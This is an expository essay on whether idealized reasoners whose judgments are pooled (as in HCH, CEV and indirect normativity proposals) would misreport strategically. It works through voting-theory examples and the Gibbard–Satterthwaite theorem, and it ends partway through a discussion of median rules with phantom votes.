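# Strategic misreporting by idealized reasoners whose verdicts are pooled

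## Idealized judgments, pooled answers and what counts as a misreport

Philosophers who ask what is right, and researchers who ask what a very capable AI should aim at, sometimes answer that it is whatever people would favour if they knew more, had longer to think and thought more clearly. This standard refers to an *idealized reasoner*, a hypothetical version of a person with knowledge, time and clarity that the actual person lacks. Some proposals rely on one idealized reasoner, while others rely on many and therefore need a way to combine their answers into one outcome.

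That last step brings in a problem from the theory of voting. A voter who knows the counting rule can sometimes get a better result by voting for something other than what she thinks best. Idealized reasoners are by construction cleverer and better informed than ordinary voters, so they seem, if anything, better placed to notice such an opportunity. If they misreport their verdicts to exploit it, the combined answer no longer reflects their conclusions, which were the reason for consulting them.

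### Why define a standard by idealized judgment

People make mistakes about what they want. Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), gives an example in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would honour his request but wouldn't help him. In a sense, Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition.

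Fred's mistake is a plain error of fact. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds messier cases in *On the limits of idealized values*. A woman passionately backs a cause without realizing that she does it to impress a friend. A man with his hand trapped under a boulder cannot bring himself to cut it off, though on calm reflection he would want himself to. A traveller prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles and Los Angeles to New York, and pays for each swap. In each case, the person's present attitude seems open to correction by what the same person would think in a better condition. Carlsmith calls the general view idealizing subjectivism. On this view, a thing is valuable relative to a person because that person would take the right sort of attitude to it after some process of idealization. The view attracts people who doubt that value is a feature of the world that we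 detect, but who still want to allow that they could be wrong about what is valuable.

Designers of AI have a more practical motive, since nobody can write down what they value. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, a page on a reference site for alignment ideas, avoids having to list those values by defining the utility U(w) of a possible world w as how good the speaker would judge w to be after idealized reflection. This approach is usually called indirect normativity, a term that comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*).

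Carlsmith is not sure that idealization can play the role its proponents give it. Correcting a person's factual errors does not settle which of her conflicting attitudes to trust. The order in which she reads books and has experiences may also change her conclusions. So even one person might have several idealized versions who disagree.

### Three proposals

HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", a name that contains itself. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, writing as paulfchristiano (2018), proposed it in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post that first appeared in 2016. He imagines a man, Hugh, with a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. When Hugh asks it something, he is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult a further copy, and so on. Christiano thought this was the best available way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment"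 precisely. Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, explained the motive on the podcast AXRP (2021). On one model, a good answer is the answer a human would give with more thought and more resources, and the copies supply both by taking on sub-questions.

If every Hugh passes the question along unchanged, the tower goes on for ever and no one does any work, so each Hugh has to break the question into smaller ones. Suppose the question is a mathematical conjecture that Hugh cannot prove, but he sees that he could with three lemmas. He sends each lemma to a copy of himself, and a copy who cannot prove his lemma splits it again. Eventually the pieces are small enough to prove outright, and each Hugh combines the proofs he receives and passes the result back up. A reader of the post asked what ten levels could achieve if each person had one day and ten questions. Christiano guessed that they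 could get roughly from knowing no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people are less optimistic. He also granted that the definition does not fix a unique answer when the questions loop back on themselves instead of shrinking.

HCH produces an answer from one person, Hugh, who consults a tree of copies of himself. It needs no outside rule for combining the copies' answers, because the Hugh at the top reads them and writes the final answer himself. To get the judgment of a hundred people with HCH, a designer would have to build a hundred such trees, and would then have a hundred answers to combine.

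An earlier proposal, from Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, also draws on one person. According to *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the proposal starts with high-resolution data about a real human and defines a virtual human as the simplest system that matches the data. The virtual human is given a great deal of computing power and the ability to copy himself, and the AI tries to maximize whatever he would then report as his value function. Replying to a forum question titled *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano distinguished the trick of specifying a mind from its inputs and outputs from the idea of finding out what someone would want by working out what the person would actually do in favourable surroundings. He thought the second was probably more important. He claimed that the proposal was, to his knowledge,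 the first precisely specified goal that did not obviously lead somewhere terrible, but he never offered it as an adequate solution to controlling AI. The scheme also depends on an answer that the person submits, and since he can copy himself, he may well set up a committee of copies before submitting it.

Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on the coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of all humankind, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had matured together, to the extent that their wishes would agree. In a later statement of the idea, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the extrapolated people know everything the AI knows. For example, the AI would act if nearly all of them wanted not to be turned into paperclips, but it would leave people alone about pizza toppings if the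 extrapolated people never agreed on those.

In CEV, the AI works out Fred's volition from its knowledge of his brain and of how he would develop, without asking Fred or an idealized version of him to report a preference. It must still combine Fred's volition with everyone else's. Yudkowsky denies that this is a majority vote, since a weak and muddled preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 percent. If the AI relied on people's own statements of how strong their preferences were, each person would have a reason to exaggerate. CEV takes those strengths directly from people's minds, and this report later considers whether that avoids the problem.

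### Why more than one answer, and how to combine them

One reason to consult many people is fairness. According to Arbital, advocates of CEV hold that a builder who extrapolates only himself and his friends is being a jerk to everyone else. A second reason is that strangers can agree on it in advance. Before anyone knows how the extrapolations will come out, Alice can't give Carol a reason to extrapolate Alice and not Bob, so extrapolating everyone is the obvious option for them to agree on. Carlsmith's worry about the order of books provides a third reason. If one person has several idealized versions who disagree, picking one is arbitrary, and a designer may prefer to consult them all.

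For each of these reasons, we need a *pooling rule*, a procedure that turns all the answers into one outcome. Four such rules come up very often.

- The average adds up the numbers that people submit and divides by how many people there are.
- The median puts the numbers in order and takes the middle one.
- Plurality lets each person name one option, and the option with the most mentions wins.
- The Borda count has each person rank the options and gives points by rank (with three options, two for first place, one for second, none for third); the highest total wins.

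Writers on idealization seldom choose a rule for pooling judgments. Carlsmith discusses versions of idealization in which many copies of one person argue, bet, trade and vote, and notes that advocates of these versions rarely describe the norms and procedures in detail. Presumably they want the copies to use the best voting rule, but if the copies disagree about which rule is best, telling them to use the best one doesn't settle the disagreement.

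### Verdict, report and misreport

A *participant* is an idealized reasoner whose answer goes into the pool. Her *verdict* is what she concludes after reflection, and her *report* is what she submits. A *misreport* is a report that differs from the verdict it purports to state and that she submits to change the outcome.

Some things that can spoil the result are not misreports under this definition. A participant who reasons badly and submits her conclusion is reporting honestly, even though her verdict is faulty. An honest report can also be harmful. In some bargaining schemes, if talks fail, one participant drawn at random decides everything. Thomas Cederborg pointed out a danger in this fallback, and Yudkowsky endorsed the point in a 2023 note on Arbital. Suppose 1 percent of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good. A 1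 percent risk of hell then cancels an almost certain prospect of heaven, and the other participants would concede nearly anything to avoid the draw. The 1 percent are reporting what they actually want, so preventing misreports would not fix the problem, which lies in the fallback. Someone with ordinary wishes who claimed to want hell for everyone else, to win the same concessions, would be misreporting.

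The forms a misreport can take depend partly on what the rule lets people submit. Exaggerating means overstating a position while keeping its direction, as when a participant who has concluded 60 submits 100. Misranking means changing the order of the options. Under a Borda count, a participant who thinks A best, B second and C worst, and sees that B is A's only serious rival, can submit A, C, B, which lowers B's score by a point and leaves A's unchanged. Under plurality, a participant misranks by naming a second favourite because the real favourite has no chance. Withholding means leaving something out, such as the lower half of a ranking or a fact that would have moved the others. Every statement in such a report may be true, so a designer who checked only for falsehoods would miss it.

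Whether an answer is a misreport also depends on the question the designer asks. If the question is "What share do you conclude should go to future generations?", a participant who has concluded 60 and replies 100 has answered falsely. If the question is instead "What number should you submit to this average?", she may work out that 100 brings the result closest to the share she thinks right, and sincerely reply 100. By the definition above, this is not a misreport, because her answer never purported to state her verdict.

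The pool receives 100 either way. So a designer cannot recover the verdicts just by choosing truthful participants. The question must also be one whose truthful answer is the verdict. In Christiano's 2012 scheme, the virtual human is asked to report his value function, but he knows that his output determines what the AI will pursue. He therefore has good reason to submit whatever would have the best effects, even if that doesn't describe what he values.

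### Five participants and an average

Suppose five participants consider how much of some resource should go to future generations, and the rule is the average. Ada concludes 0 percent, Ben 10, Cleo 50, Dan 55 and Eve 60. Each wants the result as near as possible to her or his own figure. (That is a real assumption. If the five regarded their figures as rough estimates of a single truth that all of them were after, the pull described below would weaken or vanish.)

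If all five are honest, the result is 35, which Eve thinks is much too low. As one of five, she can change the result by at most 20 points, the difference between submitting 0 and submitting 100. Submitting 100 raises it to 43, which is closer to her own judgment of 60. Dan can make the same calculation, and once he and Eve have both changed their reports, so can the others. The table shows one possible sequence, in which each participant in turn makes the best reply to the current reports.

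| Move | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Eve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 0 | 10 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 35 |
| Eve goes to 100 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 55 | 100 | 43 |
| Dan goes to 100 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 52 |
| Cleo goes to 40 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Ben goes to 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 48 |
| Cleo returns to 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

After the last move, nobody can get a better result by changing only their own report, so the reports form a Nash equilibrium. Ada and Ben want a result below 50 but have already submitted the lowest number allowed, and Dan and Eve want one above 50 but have already submitted the highest. Cleo has the result she wants. Her report of 50 matches her own conclusion only by luck. If she had concluded 45 and the other reports had stayed the same, she would have had to submit 25 to get a result of 45.

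The economists Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, worked out the general case. They did not invent the rule for the purpose: where a tax system lets each payer choose which of two uses the money goes to, as Ontario does with school taxes, the final split is an average of the payers' choices, with each payer's share of the tax as the weight. Their voters have *single-peaked preferences*, meaning that each has one best point on the line and likes results less the further they lie from it on either side. Each voter also knows the others' best points. A voter's best reply depends only on what the others' reports add up to:

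- if the result would exceed her best point even with her own report at 0, she submits 0;
- if it would fall short even with her report at 100, she submits 100;
- otherwise she submits the one number that lands the result on her best point.

This is why nearly all reports end at the extremes. A participant whose best point lies above the result keeps gaining by raising her report until she reaches 100, and one whose best point lies below it keeps gaining by lowering hers until she reaches 0. Only a participant whose best point coincides with the result can settle on a report in between. With five equal participants, the range of best points that one of them can match exactly is 20 points wide. With a hundred, it is 1 point wide, and almost no one's best point will fall within it.

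The reports no longer show how far each participant's verdict was from the result. Suppose five other participants conclude 45, 49, 50, 51 and 52. They nearly agree, but when reports are averaged, their equilibrium reports are 0, 0, 50, 100 and 100, the same as those of Ada and her colleagues. Someone who saw only the reports could tell which two participants wanted less than 50 and which two wanted more, but the average of the five verdicts could be anything from just over 30 to just under 70.

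The equilibrium result itself has a tidy description. Renault and Trannoy proved that there is always exactly one, and that it is the median of a longer list: the participants' true positions together with a set of fixed points that depend only on their weights. Put the n participants in order from the highest best point b₁ to the lowest bₙ, and let Wₖ be the combined weight of the top k, on a scale where all the weights sum to 1 and positions run from 0 to 1. Then the result is

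y* = median(b₁, …, bₙ, W₁, …, Wₙ₋₁).

With five equal weights, the fixed points are 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. These would be the results if one, two, three or four participants submitted 100 and the rest submitted 0. In the example, the combined list is 0, 10, 20, 40, 50, 55, 60, 60, 80, and its middle entry is 50.

When the middle entry is a fixed point, the result may be nobody's favourite. In Renault and Trannoy's illustration, four equal voters favour 20, 40, 60 and 80, and the fixed points are 25, 50 and 75. All four misreport, submitting either 0 or 100, and the result is 50, the same as if all had been honest. But if only one of them had been honest, the result would have moved away from that voter's favourite. For example, if the voter at 80 had submitted 80 while the others kept to the extremes, the result would have fallen to 45.

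Strategic reporting can distort an average only to a limited extent, so the average still means something. In a later version of the work, Renault and Trannoy found that when the true average is one half, the equilibrium in a very large group lies within about 0.2 of it on either side. In the worst case, 71 percent of people have a best point just above 0.71 and the rest want 0, so the true average is about 0.5. The 71 percent all submit 1 and the others submit 0, which gives a result of 0.71. An error of that size may be tolerable in a tax, but it is hard to dismiss in a standard that is supposed to consist in what idealized people conclude, because it reflects the arithmetic of the rule and nothing that any of them thought about the question.

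### Four responses

One view is that no choice of rule solves the problem, because under any acceptable way of pooling answers among three or more outcomes, some participant will in some situation do better by misreporting. Another is that the designer can pick a rule under which participants do best by answering honestly, such as the median when preferences are single-peaked on a line. Others reply that the problem arises only for actual voters, because idealized reasoners would be honest, or because their verdicts can be read off directly without asking them for a report. The remaining proposal is to hide the pooling rule from the participants, or the fact that their answers are pooled at all, so that they have nothing to be strategic about.

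## The case that no acceptable pooling rule removes the incentive

A designer who sees strategic reports distort an average will want to try another rule. When the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda heard the complaint that people could vote strategically under his own method, the Borda count, he replied that he had intended it only for honest men. The computer scientist Shah repeats this remark in his lecture slides.

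According to *Allan Gibbard* (Vlek, 2009), the philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson suspected in 1961 that under any voting procedure, some voter would sometimes gain by voting insincerely. They could prove a result of this kind only for a special class of procedures. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) proved the general claim for every significant procedure that leaves nothing to chance. The economist Mark Satterthwaite reached the result independently and published it in 1975. Gibbard and Satterthwaite both built on Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions.

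The pessimistic response rests on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If the theorem applies to idealized reasoners, replacing the average with another acceptable rule would not remove the incentive to misreport.

### A Borda count that one participant can turn

Suppose that Ada, Ben and Cleo rank three options in the order A, B, C, while Dan and Eve rank them B, C, A. An option earns two points for each first place and one for each second place, and ties go to the option that comes first alphabetically.

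| Reports | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five honest | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| Ada reports A, C, B | 6 | 6 | 3 | A |
| Ada, Ben and Cleo all report A, C, B | 6 | 4 | 5 | A |
| Dan and Eve then report C, B, A | 6 | 2 | 7 | C |

With honest reports, B beats A by 7 points to 6. Ada prefers A and already gives it as many points as she can, but she can take one from B by ranking it below C. A and B then tie at 6, and A wins the tie. Dan and Eve can't prevent this, because they already rank A last and neither B nor C can get more than 6 points.

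The same trick backfires if Ben and Cleo also use it. The three then give C enough points that Dan and Eve can make it win by moving it to the top of their own rankings, which they do because they prefer C to A. Ada, Ben and Cleo end up with the option all three like least.

### The theorem and its conditions

A pooling rule f takes a list of rankings (P₁, …, Pₙ), one from each participant, and returns an outcome. It is strategy-proof if, for every participant i, every such list and every other ranking Pᵢ′ that she might submit,

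f(P₁, …, Pᵢ, …, Pₙ) stands at least as high in Pᵢ as f(P₁, …, Pᵢ′, …, Pₙ).

A rule is strategy-proof if no participant can ever do better by submitting something other than their true ranking, whatever the others submit. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a deterministic rule returns a single outcome for every possible list of rankings, can yield at least three different outcomes and is strategy-proof, then it is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed participant's favourite among the possible outcomes always wins.

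Each condition matters, since a designer who gives up any one of them can have all the rest.

| Condition given up | A rule that meets all the others |
|---|---|
| A single outcome | Return every option that somebody ranks first |
| No use of chance | Draw a participant at random and take her first choice |
| At least three possible outcomes | Hold a majority vote between A and B and ignore C |
| Every ranking allowed | Take the median, when preferences are single-peaked on a line |
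| No dictator | Always take Ada's first choice |
| Strategy-proofness | Use the Borda count |

Designers who want to remove the incentive to misreport take lotteries and restrictions on preferences most seriously. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard 1977) treats lotteries separately. A rule with only one possible outcome is also strategy-proof, but it makes no use of the reports.

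Ruling out a dictator is a very weak demand for equality. It still allows grossly unfair rules, such as one where Ada's first choice wins unless the other four participants all rank the same other option first. Suppose Ada wants A, while Ben, Cleo and Dan want B, and Eve ranks the options C, B, A. If Eve is honest, A wins, which is her worst outcome. If she puts B first, the four agree and B wins. So even a rule that leaves nearly all the power with one participant can be manipulated, as long as the others sometimes have a say.

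Some idealizations, such as HCH, are dictatorial by design. The Hugh at the top of the tree writes the final answer, which makes him a dictator in the theorem's sense, so no pooling rule gives him a reason to misstate his view. But a designer who wants the combined judgment of a hundred people can't accept this solution, because it lets one person decide the verdict.

### Why the theorem is true

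The proof below is close to one in Reny's *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (2001). Reny adapted a method that Geanakoplos devised for Arrow's theorem, which others had used before it was published in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (2005). The method is to start from unanimous rankings, change them one participant at a time, and find the participant whose change alters the result.

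Suppose A, B and C can each win under a strategy-proof rule, and one participant changes the winner from A to B by changing her report while the others keep theirs. Her old report must have ranked A above B, or else someone who truly held that ranking would gain by submitting the new one. By the same reasoning, her new report must rank B above A, or else someone who truly held that ranking would gain by submitting the old one. So a participant can change the winner from A to B only by moving B from below A to above it. A winner therefore keeps winning as long as nobody moves another option past it, a property called monotonicity.

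Two consequences follow.

- If everyone ranks A first, A wins. Some list of reports makes A win, since A is a possible outcome. Change those reports one by one into reports that put A first, and nothing moves past A.
- If everyone ranks C above B, B cannot win. Suppose it did. Moving C to the top of every ranking would move nothing past B, so B would still win, but now everyone ranks C first and C has to win.

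*A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) also includes the converse, that any monotonic rule respecting unanimity is strategy-proof and can produce every option.

Now let all five participants report A, C, B, so that A wins. Starting with Ada, each in turn lifts B, first past C and then past A, until her report is B, A, C. Only B ever moves past A, so each change either leaves A the winner or makes B the winner. At the end, everyone ranks B first and B wins, so one participant's change must have switched the winner from A to B. Suppose it was Cleo's. The first two rows of the table show the reports just before and just after she lifts B past A.

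| Row | Ada and Ben | Cleo | Dan and Eve | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, A, C | A, B, C | A, C, B | A |
| 2 | B, A, C | B, A, C | A, C, B | B |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, A, C | C, A, B | B |
| 4 | B, C, A | A, B, C | C, A, B | A |
| 5 | C, B, A | A, C, B | C, A, B | A |
| 6 | C, B, A | A, C, B | C, B, A | A |

The remaining rows strip A of all its support except Cleo's.

- Row 3: the other four swap A and C. Nothing moves past B, so B still wins.
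- Row 4: Cleo puts A back above B. Only A moves past B, so the winner is A or B. If it were B, the other four could return to their reports in row 1 without moving anything past B, and B would win there too. But A wins in row 1, so A wins here.
- Row 5: Ada, Ben and Cleo swap B and C. Nothing moves past A, so A still wins.
- Row 6: Dan and Eve move B above A, so the winner is A or B. Everyone ranks C above B, which excludes B. A wins.

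In row 6, A wins because Cleo puts it first, even though the other four participants put it last. If those four change their reports, no option can move from below A to above it, because they already rank every other option above A. So A wins whenever Cleo ranks it first.

The labels A, B and C were arbitrary, so for each option there is some participant who can make it win by ranking it first. That participant must always be Cleo, because if Dan could do this for B, then A and B would both have to win when Cleo ranked A first and Dan ranked B first. Cleo's first choice therefore always wins, which makes her a dictator. The same steps work with more than three options and any number of participants.

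Nipkow (2026), in *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite*, proved the theorem in a form a computer can check. Bonifacio (2023) took another route, which makes the result less surprising. He first showed that a strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity can depend only on first choices. This is roughly because, if a rule gives weight to where Ada puts B in the lower part of her ranking, she may be able to use that position to help A, as she did under the Borda count.

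The proof concerns only the rule and the rankings that people might hold. No step depends on how clever, well informed or patient the participants are, so the theorem applies unchanged to idealized participants.

### Essays, grades and long debates

Gibbard's 1973 paper shows that the problem is not limited to rankings, the format considered so far. It also covers idealized reasoners who write essays, grade every option out of a thousand, state how strongly they feel, or debate at length before their verdicts are pooled, which makes it more important here than the theorem about rankings.

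Gibbard proved his result for what he called a game form. Each participant i picks an action, or strategy, from some set Sᵢ, and the choices together fix an outcome:

g: S₁ × … × Sₙ → X.

The strategy sets can contain anything. As Vlek points out, a strategy can also be a plan for every eventuality, such as answering one argument if Ben opens with it and another if he doesn't. So a debate in several rounds, a negotiation, and a vote on which voting rule to use are all game forms. Carlsmith's assemblies of copies who argue, bet, trade and vote are game forms too, provided that chance plays no part in deciding the outcome.

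A strategy is dominant for a participant if it achieves her goals at least as well as any alternative, whatever the others do. Gibbard proved that if a game form has at least three possible outcomes, and every participant has a dominant strategy whatever her preferences, then one participant is a dictator who can force any of the outcomes.

The theorem about rankings suggests why. Suppose that the format is an essay and that each participant always has a dominant essay. She could then give her ranking to a clerk, who would write the best essay for a person with that ranking. The clerks and the essay procedure together make up a rule that turns rankings into outcomes. Nobody would gain by giving her clerk a false ranking, because the essay written for her true ranking is already at least as good as any other. The combined rule is therefore strategy-proof, and if it has three possible outcomes,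 it has a dictator. (Gibbard himself argued in the opposite direction, proving the result for game forms and deriving the one about rankings from it.)

Approval voting shows what it means to lack a dominant strategy. Each participant approves as many options as she likes, the option with the most approvals wins, and ties again go to the earlier letter. Eve, one of three participants, ranks the options C, B, A.

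- If one of the others approves only B and the other only C, Eve should approve C alone, which makes C win. Approving B as well would create a tie that B wins.
- If one approves only A and the other only B, Eve should approve both B and C, which makes B win. Approving C alone would create a three-way tie, and A, her worst option, would win it.

No single ballot is best in both cases. Yet neither of these ballots is a lie, since Eve prefers C to B and both to A. Vlek points out that, in general, a game form does not specify which strategy is honest. To call a game form manipulable, one must first add a dictionary that gives the honest message for each set of preferences.

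Applied to essays, Gibbard's theorem shows that, unless there is a dictator, some participant with some preferences has no essay that is best whatever the others write, so her best choice depends on what she expects them to write. It does not show that anyone would write something false. But two participants with the same verdict may submit different essays because they make different guesses about the rest of the group, and a designer who wanted to learn their verdicts would find that almost as troublesome as lying.

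Suppose that, to catch strategic answers, a procedure compares each participant's answer with her answers to thousands of earlier questions. If she knows about the comparison, those earlier answers are also part of her strategy, and the procedure is a larger game form. Gibbard's theorem would not apply, however, to a procedure that read verdicts directly from participants' minds, because the participants would not choose anything.

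Many proposals for combining values would use people's statements of how strongly they prefer one option to another. Arrow thought that one could find out whether a person prefers x to y by offering her the choice, but that there was no reliable way to find out how much she prefers it. Dasgupta and Maskin supported this view in *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule* (2020) by proving that voting rules based on such intensities cannot be strategy-proof.

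### Rules that return several outcomes

In the Borda example, Ada's misreport only produced a tie, which alphabetical order then broke in her favor. One could therefore blame the tie-break instead of the Borda count. Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues (2016) raise this as a general limitation of the theorem in the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*. A rule that treats all participants alike and all options alike must sometimes produce a tie, so perhaps the tie-break creates the incentive to misreport.

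John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz examined rules that may return several winners. Whether a participant gains by misreporting then depends on how she compares sets of winners. They considered optimists, who judge a set by the option in it they like best, and pessimists, who judge it by the one they like least. They proved that if there are at least three options, every option can win, and neither optimists nor pessimists can ever gain by misreporting, then the rule has a *nominator*, a participant whose first choice is always among the winners.

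A nominator has less power than a dictator, but the result is still severe if the designer wants to treat participants alike, because every participant must then be a nominator. The winners must therefore include every option that anyone ranks first. If a hundred participants each have a different first choice, the rule returns at least a hundred winners. An AI that has to act needs a narrower result, but if a fixed procedure then picks one winner from the set, the two steps together form a single-outcome rule, and the original theorem applies to it.

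A designer might also want a complete group ranking. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) considers participants who prefer group rankings that order fewer pairs of options differently from their own. For an even number of participants and enough options, no strategy-proof rule both treats participants alike and respects unanimity. But a computer search found rules that meet all these conditions for four options and three or five participants. The impossibility extends to odd numbers of participants if there are at least five options and the rule meets a stronger requirement than unanimity, which is that the group ranking must put x above y whenever all participants but one do.

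### From a possible gain to an actual misreport

A rule is manipulable if one participant could gain by misreporting in at least one situation, and the theorem establishes only that such a situation exists. A rule with one such situation in a billion still counts as manipulable. According to Brandt and colleagues, a lone voter can be certain of success only if she knows how each of the others will vote, is sure that none of them will vote strategically, and has the computing power to work out whether changing her ballot can help. Ada's trick under the Borda count depended on all three conditions, and it could give her the worst outcome if Ben and Cleo tried the same trick.

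Fioravanti (2026) notes in *Obvious group manipulations in voting* that the theorem covers both easy misreports, which anyone would recognize, and hard ones, whose success depends on detailed information about the other voters. Economists have defined a narrower class of obvious manipulations by comparing the best and worst outcomes that each report could bring. Many familiar rules are manipulable, but not obviously so under this definition.

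Vlek lists three things that keep voters in actual elections from manipulating: ignorance, integrity and stupidity. She quotes a remark from a guide to political philosophy that the ignorance and stupidity are "just the ordinary conditions of human existence". But to idealize a participant is to remove those conditions. If the participant also knows a great deal about the others, as she would if she knew everything the AI knows, only integrity is left to keep her from manipulating.

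Integrity may be enough to prevent misreporting, even under a rule that can be manipulated. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) distinguishes an opportunity to manipulate from a decision to use it. The decision depends on what people know about each other's judgments and on whether they care about being truthful as well as about the outcome. The theorem covers only preferences over outcomes, and no ranking of A, B and C can express a preference for losing honestly over winning by a misreport.

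A misreport does not always make the outcome worse. In the Borda example, three of the five participants rank A first, and Ada's misreport made A win instead of B. Macmillan's *The Manipulability of Voting Systems*, a textbook chapter, compares manipulating a vote to bidding less for a lamp at a sealed auction than it is worth to you. That comparison suits elections, where people vote to get their way, but it fits less well with a standard that defines what is right by what idealized people conclude. Under such a standard, even a harmless misreport makes the outcome depend partly on who guessed well about the others.

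### Two-option questions and the range of possible verdicts

Majority voting is strategy-proof when only two outcomes are possible. A vote for B can only help B, so a participant who prefers A has no reason to cast one. Some questions a designer might put to idealized reasoners have this form, such as whether an AI should carry out a particular plan or do nothing.

Splitting a larger question into two-option votes does not preserve this advantage. Suppose Ada ranks three options A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cleo ranks them C, A, B. They vote first between A and B, and then between the winner and C. With honest votes A beats B, and C then beats A, which is Ada's worst outcome. If she votes for B in the first round, B beats A and goes on to beat C. Each round offers two options, but the procedure as a whole has three possible outcomes, so the theorem covers it. (Sets of yes-or-no questions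 with logical links between the answers raise a related difficulty.)

Someone also has to choose the two options. Brandt and colleagues retell a case that Pliny the Younger described in a letter in AD 105. The Roman Senate had to decide whether to acquit, banish or execute a group of prisoners. Acquittal had the most supporters but no majority. A senator who wanted a harsh sentence withdrew the proposal to execute, its supporters moved to banishment, and banishment won. With two options left, no senator had a reason to misreport his preference between them, but cutting the list to those two had decided the result.

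The escape also fails if strength of feeling counts, as Yudkowsky wants, and the AI has to rely on what participants state. Each participant would do best to claim the greatest strength allowed, whatever the others did. Gibbard's theorem permits such a dominant strategy when there are two outcomes, but here nearly everyone who followed it would be exaggerating. The totals would amount to a headcount, with no information about how strongly participants felt.

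The assumption that any ranking may occur is more open to challenge. The proof above uses all six rankings of A, B and C. Suppose the options lie on a line with B in the middle, for example a low, a medium and a high share of resources for future generations. If participants have single-peaked preferences, none of them puts the medium share last, so the rankings A, C, B and C, A, B cannot occur. The proof starts with all five participants reporting A, C, B, so it does not apply to this question.

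A pessimist can reply that designers consult idealized reasoners because they don't know what such reasoners would conclude, so it is rash to rule out any verdict in advance. This reply is strong for open questions, such as what an AI should value, where the options have no natural order. It is weaker for questions about an amount, because a designer can have good reason to expect each reasoner to prefer results closer to its own figure without having any idea what the figures will be.

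## The case for choosing a rule under which honesty pays

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that devises rules for people who will pursue their own aims. A mechanism designer looks for a condition of the impossibility theorem that she can drop, such as the requirement that the rule handle every possible ranking. If she finds one, she can choose a strategy-proof rule and no longer has to rely on participants being honest by nature.

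A strategy-proof rule suits idealized reasoners better than ordinary voters. Ordinary people sometimes misreport even under such a rule because they don't see that they have nothing to gain, but an idealized reasoner would see this. She would gain nothing by misreporting even if she knew the others' reports, because honesty serves her at least as well as any other report, whatever the others report. But every known strategy-proof rule either works only for some questions and some preferences or gives up much of what the designer wanted from pooling.

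### Majority votes and the choice of options

Majority voting between two options is strategy-proof because a vote can only help the option it names. This remains true if the designer requires a larger majority, such as four votes out of five before an AI may act. Each participant only needs to prefer one option to the other, and need not say by how much.

The hard part is choosing the two options. Suppose the five participants whose verdicts on the share for future generations were 0, 10, 50, 55 and 60 percent vote on a single proposal. The share stays at 0 if the proposal fails, and each participant prefers the result nearer to their own verdict. A drafter who wants the share to be as large as possible can propose 99 percent. Cleo, whose verdict is 50, votes for it because 99 is 49 points from her verdict and 0 is 50 points away. Dan and Eve also vote for it, and it passes by three votes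 to two. The resulting share is 39 points above the highest verdict, even though all five voted honestly.

A series of two-option votes gives the same power to whoever sets the order. In the earlier example where A beat B and then lost to C, B would have beaten C, so with honest votes, whichever option the organizer holds back for the second round wins. If the participants propose the options or the order, their proposals become part of the procedure, and Gibbard's theorem still applies. Majority voting therefore protects honesty only after someone has narrowed the question to two options by other means.

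### The median and its fixed votes

When the options lie on a line and preferences are single-peaked, the designer can take the median of the reports. If the reports are 0, 10, 50, 55 and 60, the median is 50. Eve, at 60, would like a higher result, but her report is already above the median, so raising it to 100 changes nothing. She could change the result only by reporting a figure below 50, which would move it further from 60. If she reported 20, for example, the median would be 20. Ada and Ben want a lower result but could only raise it, and Cleo already has the result she wants. In general, a participant can move the median only by moving her report to the other side of it, and this moves the result away from her best point.

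Groups do no better than individuals by misreporting. If Dan and Eve both raised their reports, the result would not change, because both are already above the median. A group containing both Ada and Eve could move the result, but any move would make one of them worse off.

The median belongs to a larger family. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules that ask each participant only for a best point. He showed that every such rule that is strategy-proof, treats participants alike and is efficient can be built by adding fixed votes to the participants' own and taking the median of the whole list. (Efficient means that no other result would be better for someone and worse for no one.) With n participants, the designer adds at most n − 1 fixed votes, which economists now call phantom votes:

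result = median(x₁, …, xₙ, p₁, …, pₙ₋₁).

The designer chooses the phantoms before anyone reports. They count as extra verdicts that stay the same whatever the participants report, so honesty remains each participant's best strategy. The table shows how four phantoms affect the pooling of the five verdicts.

| Phantom votes | Result | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 100, 100 | 50 | They cancel out and leave the plain median |
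| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | The lowest report always wins |
| 30, 30, 30, 30 | 30 | The result stays at 30 unless all five reports lie on the same side of it |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50 | The result matches the equilibrium under the average |

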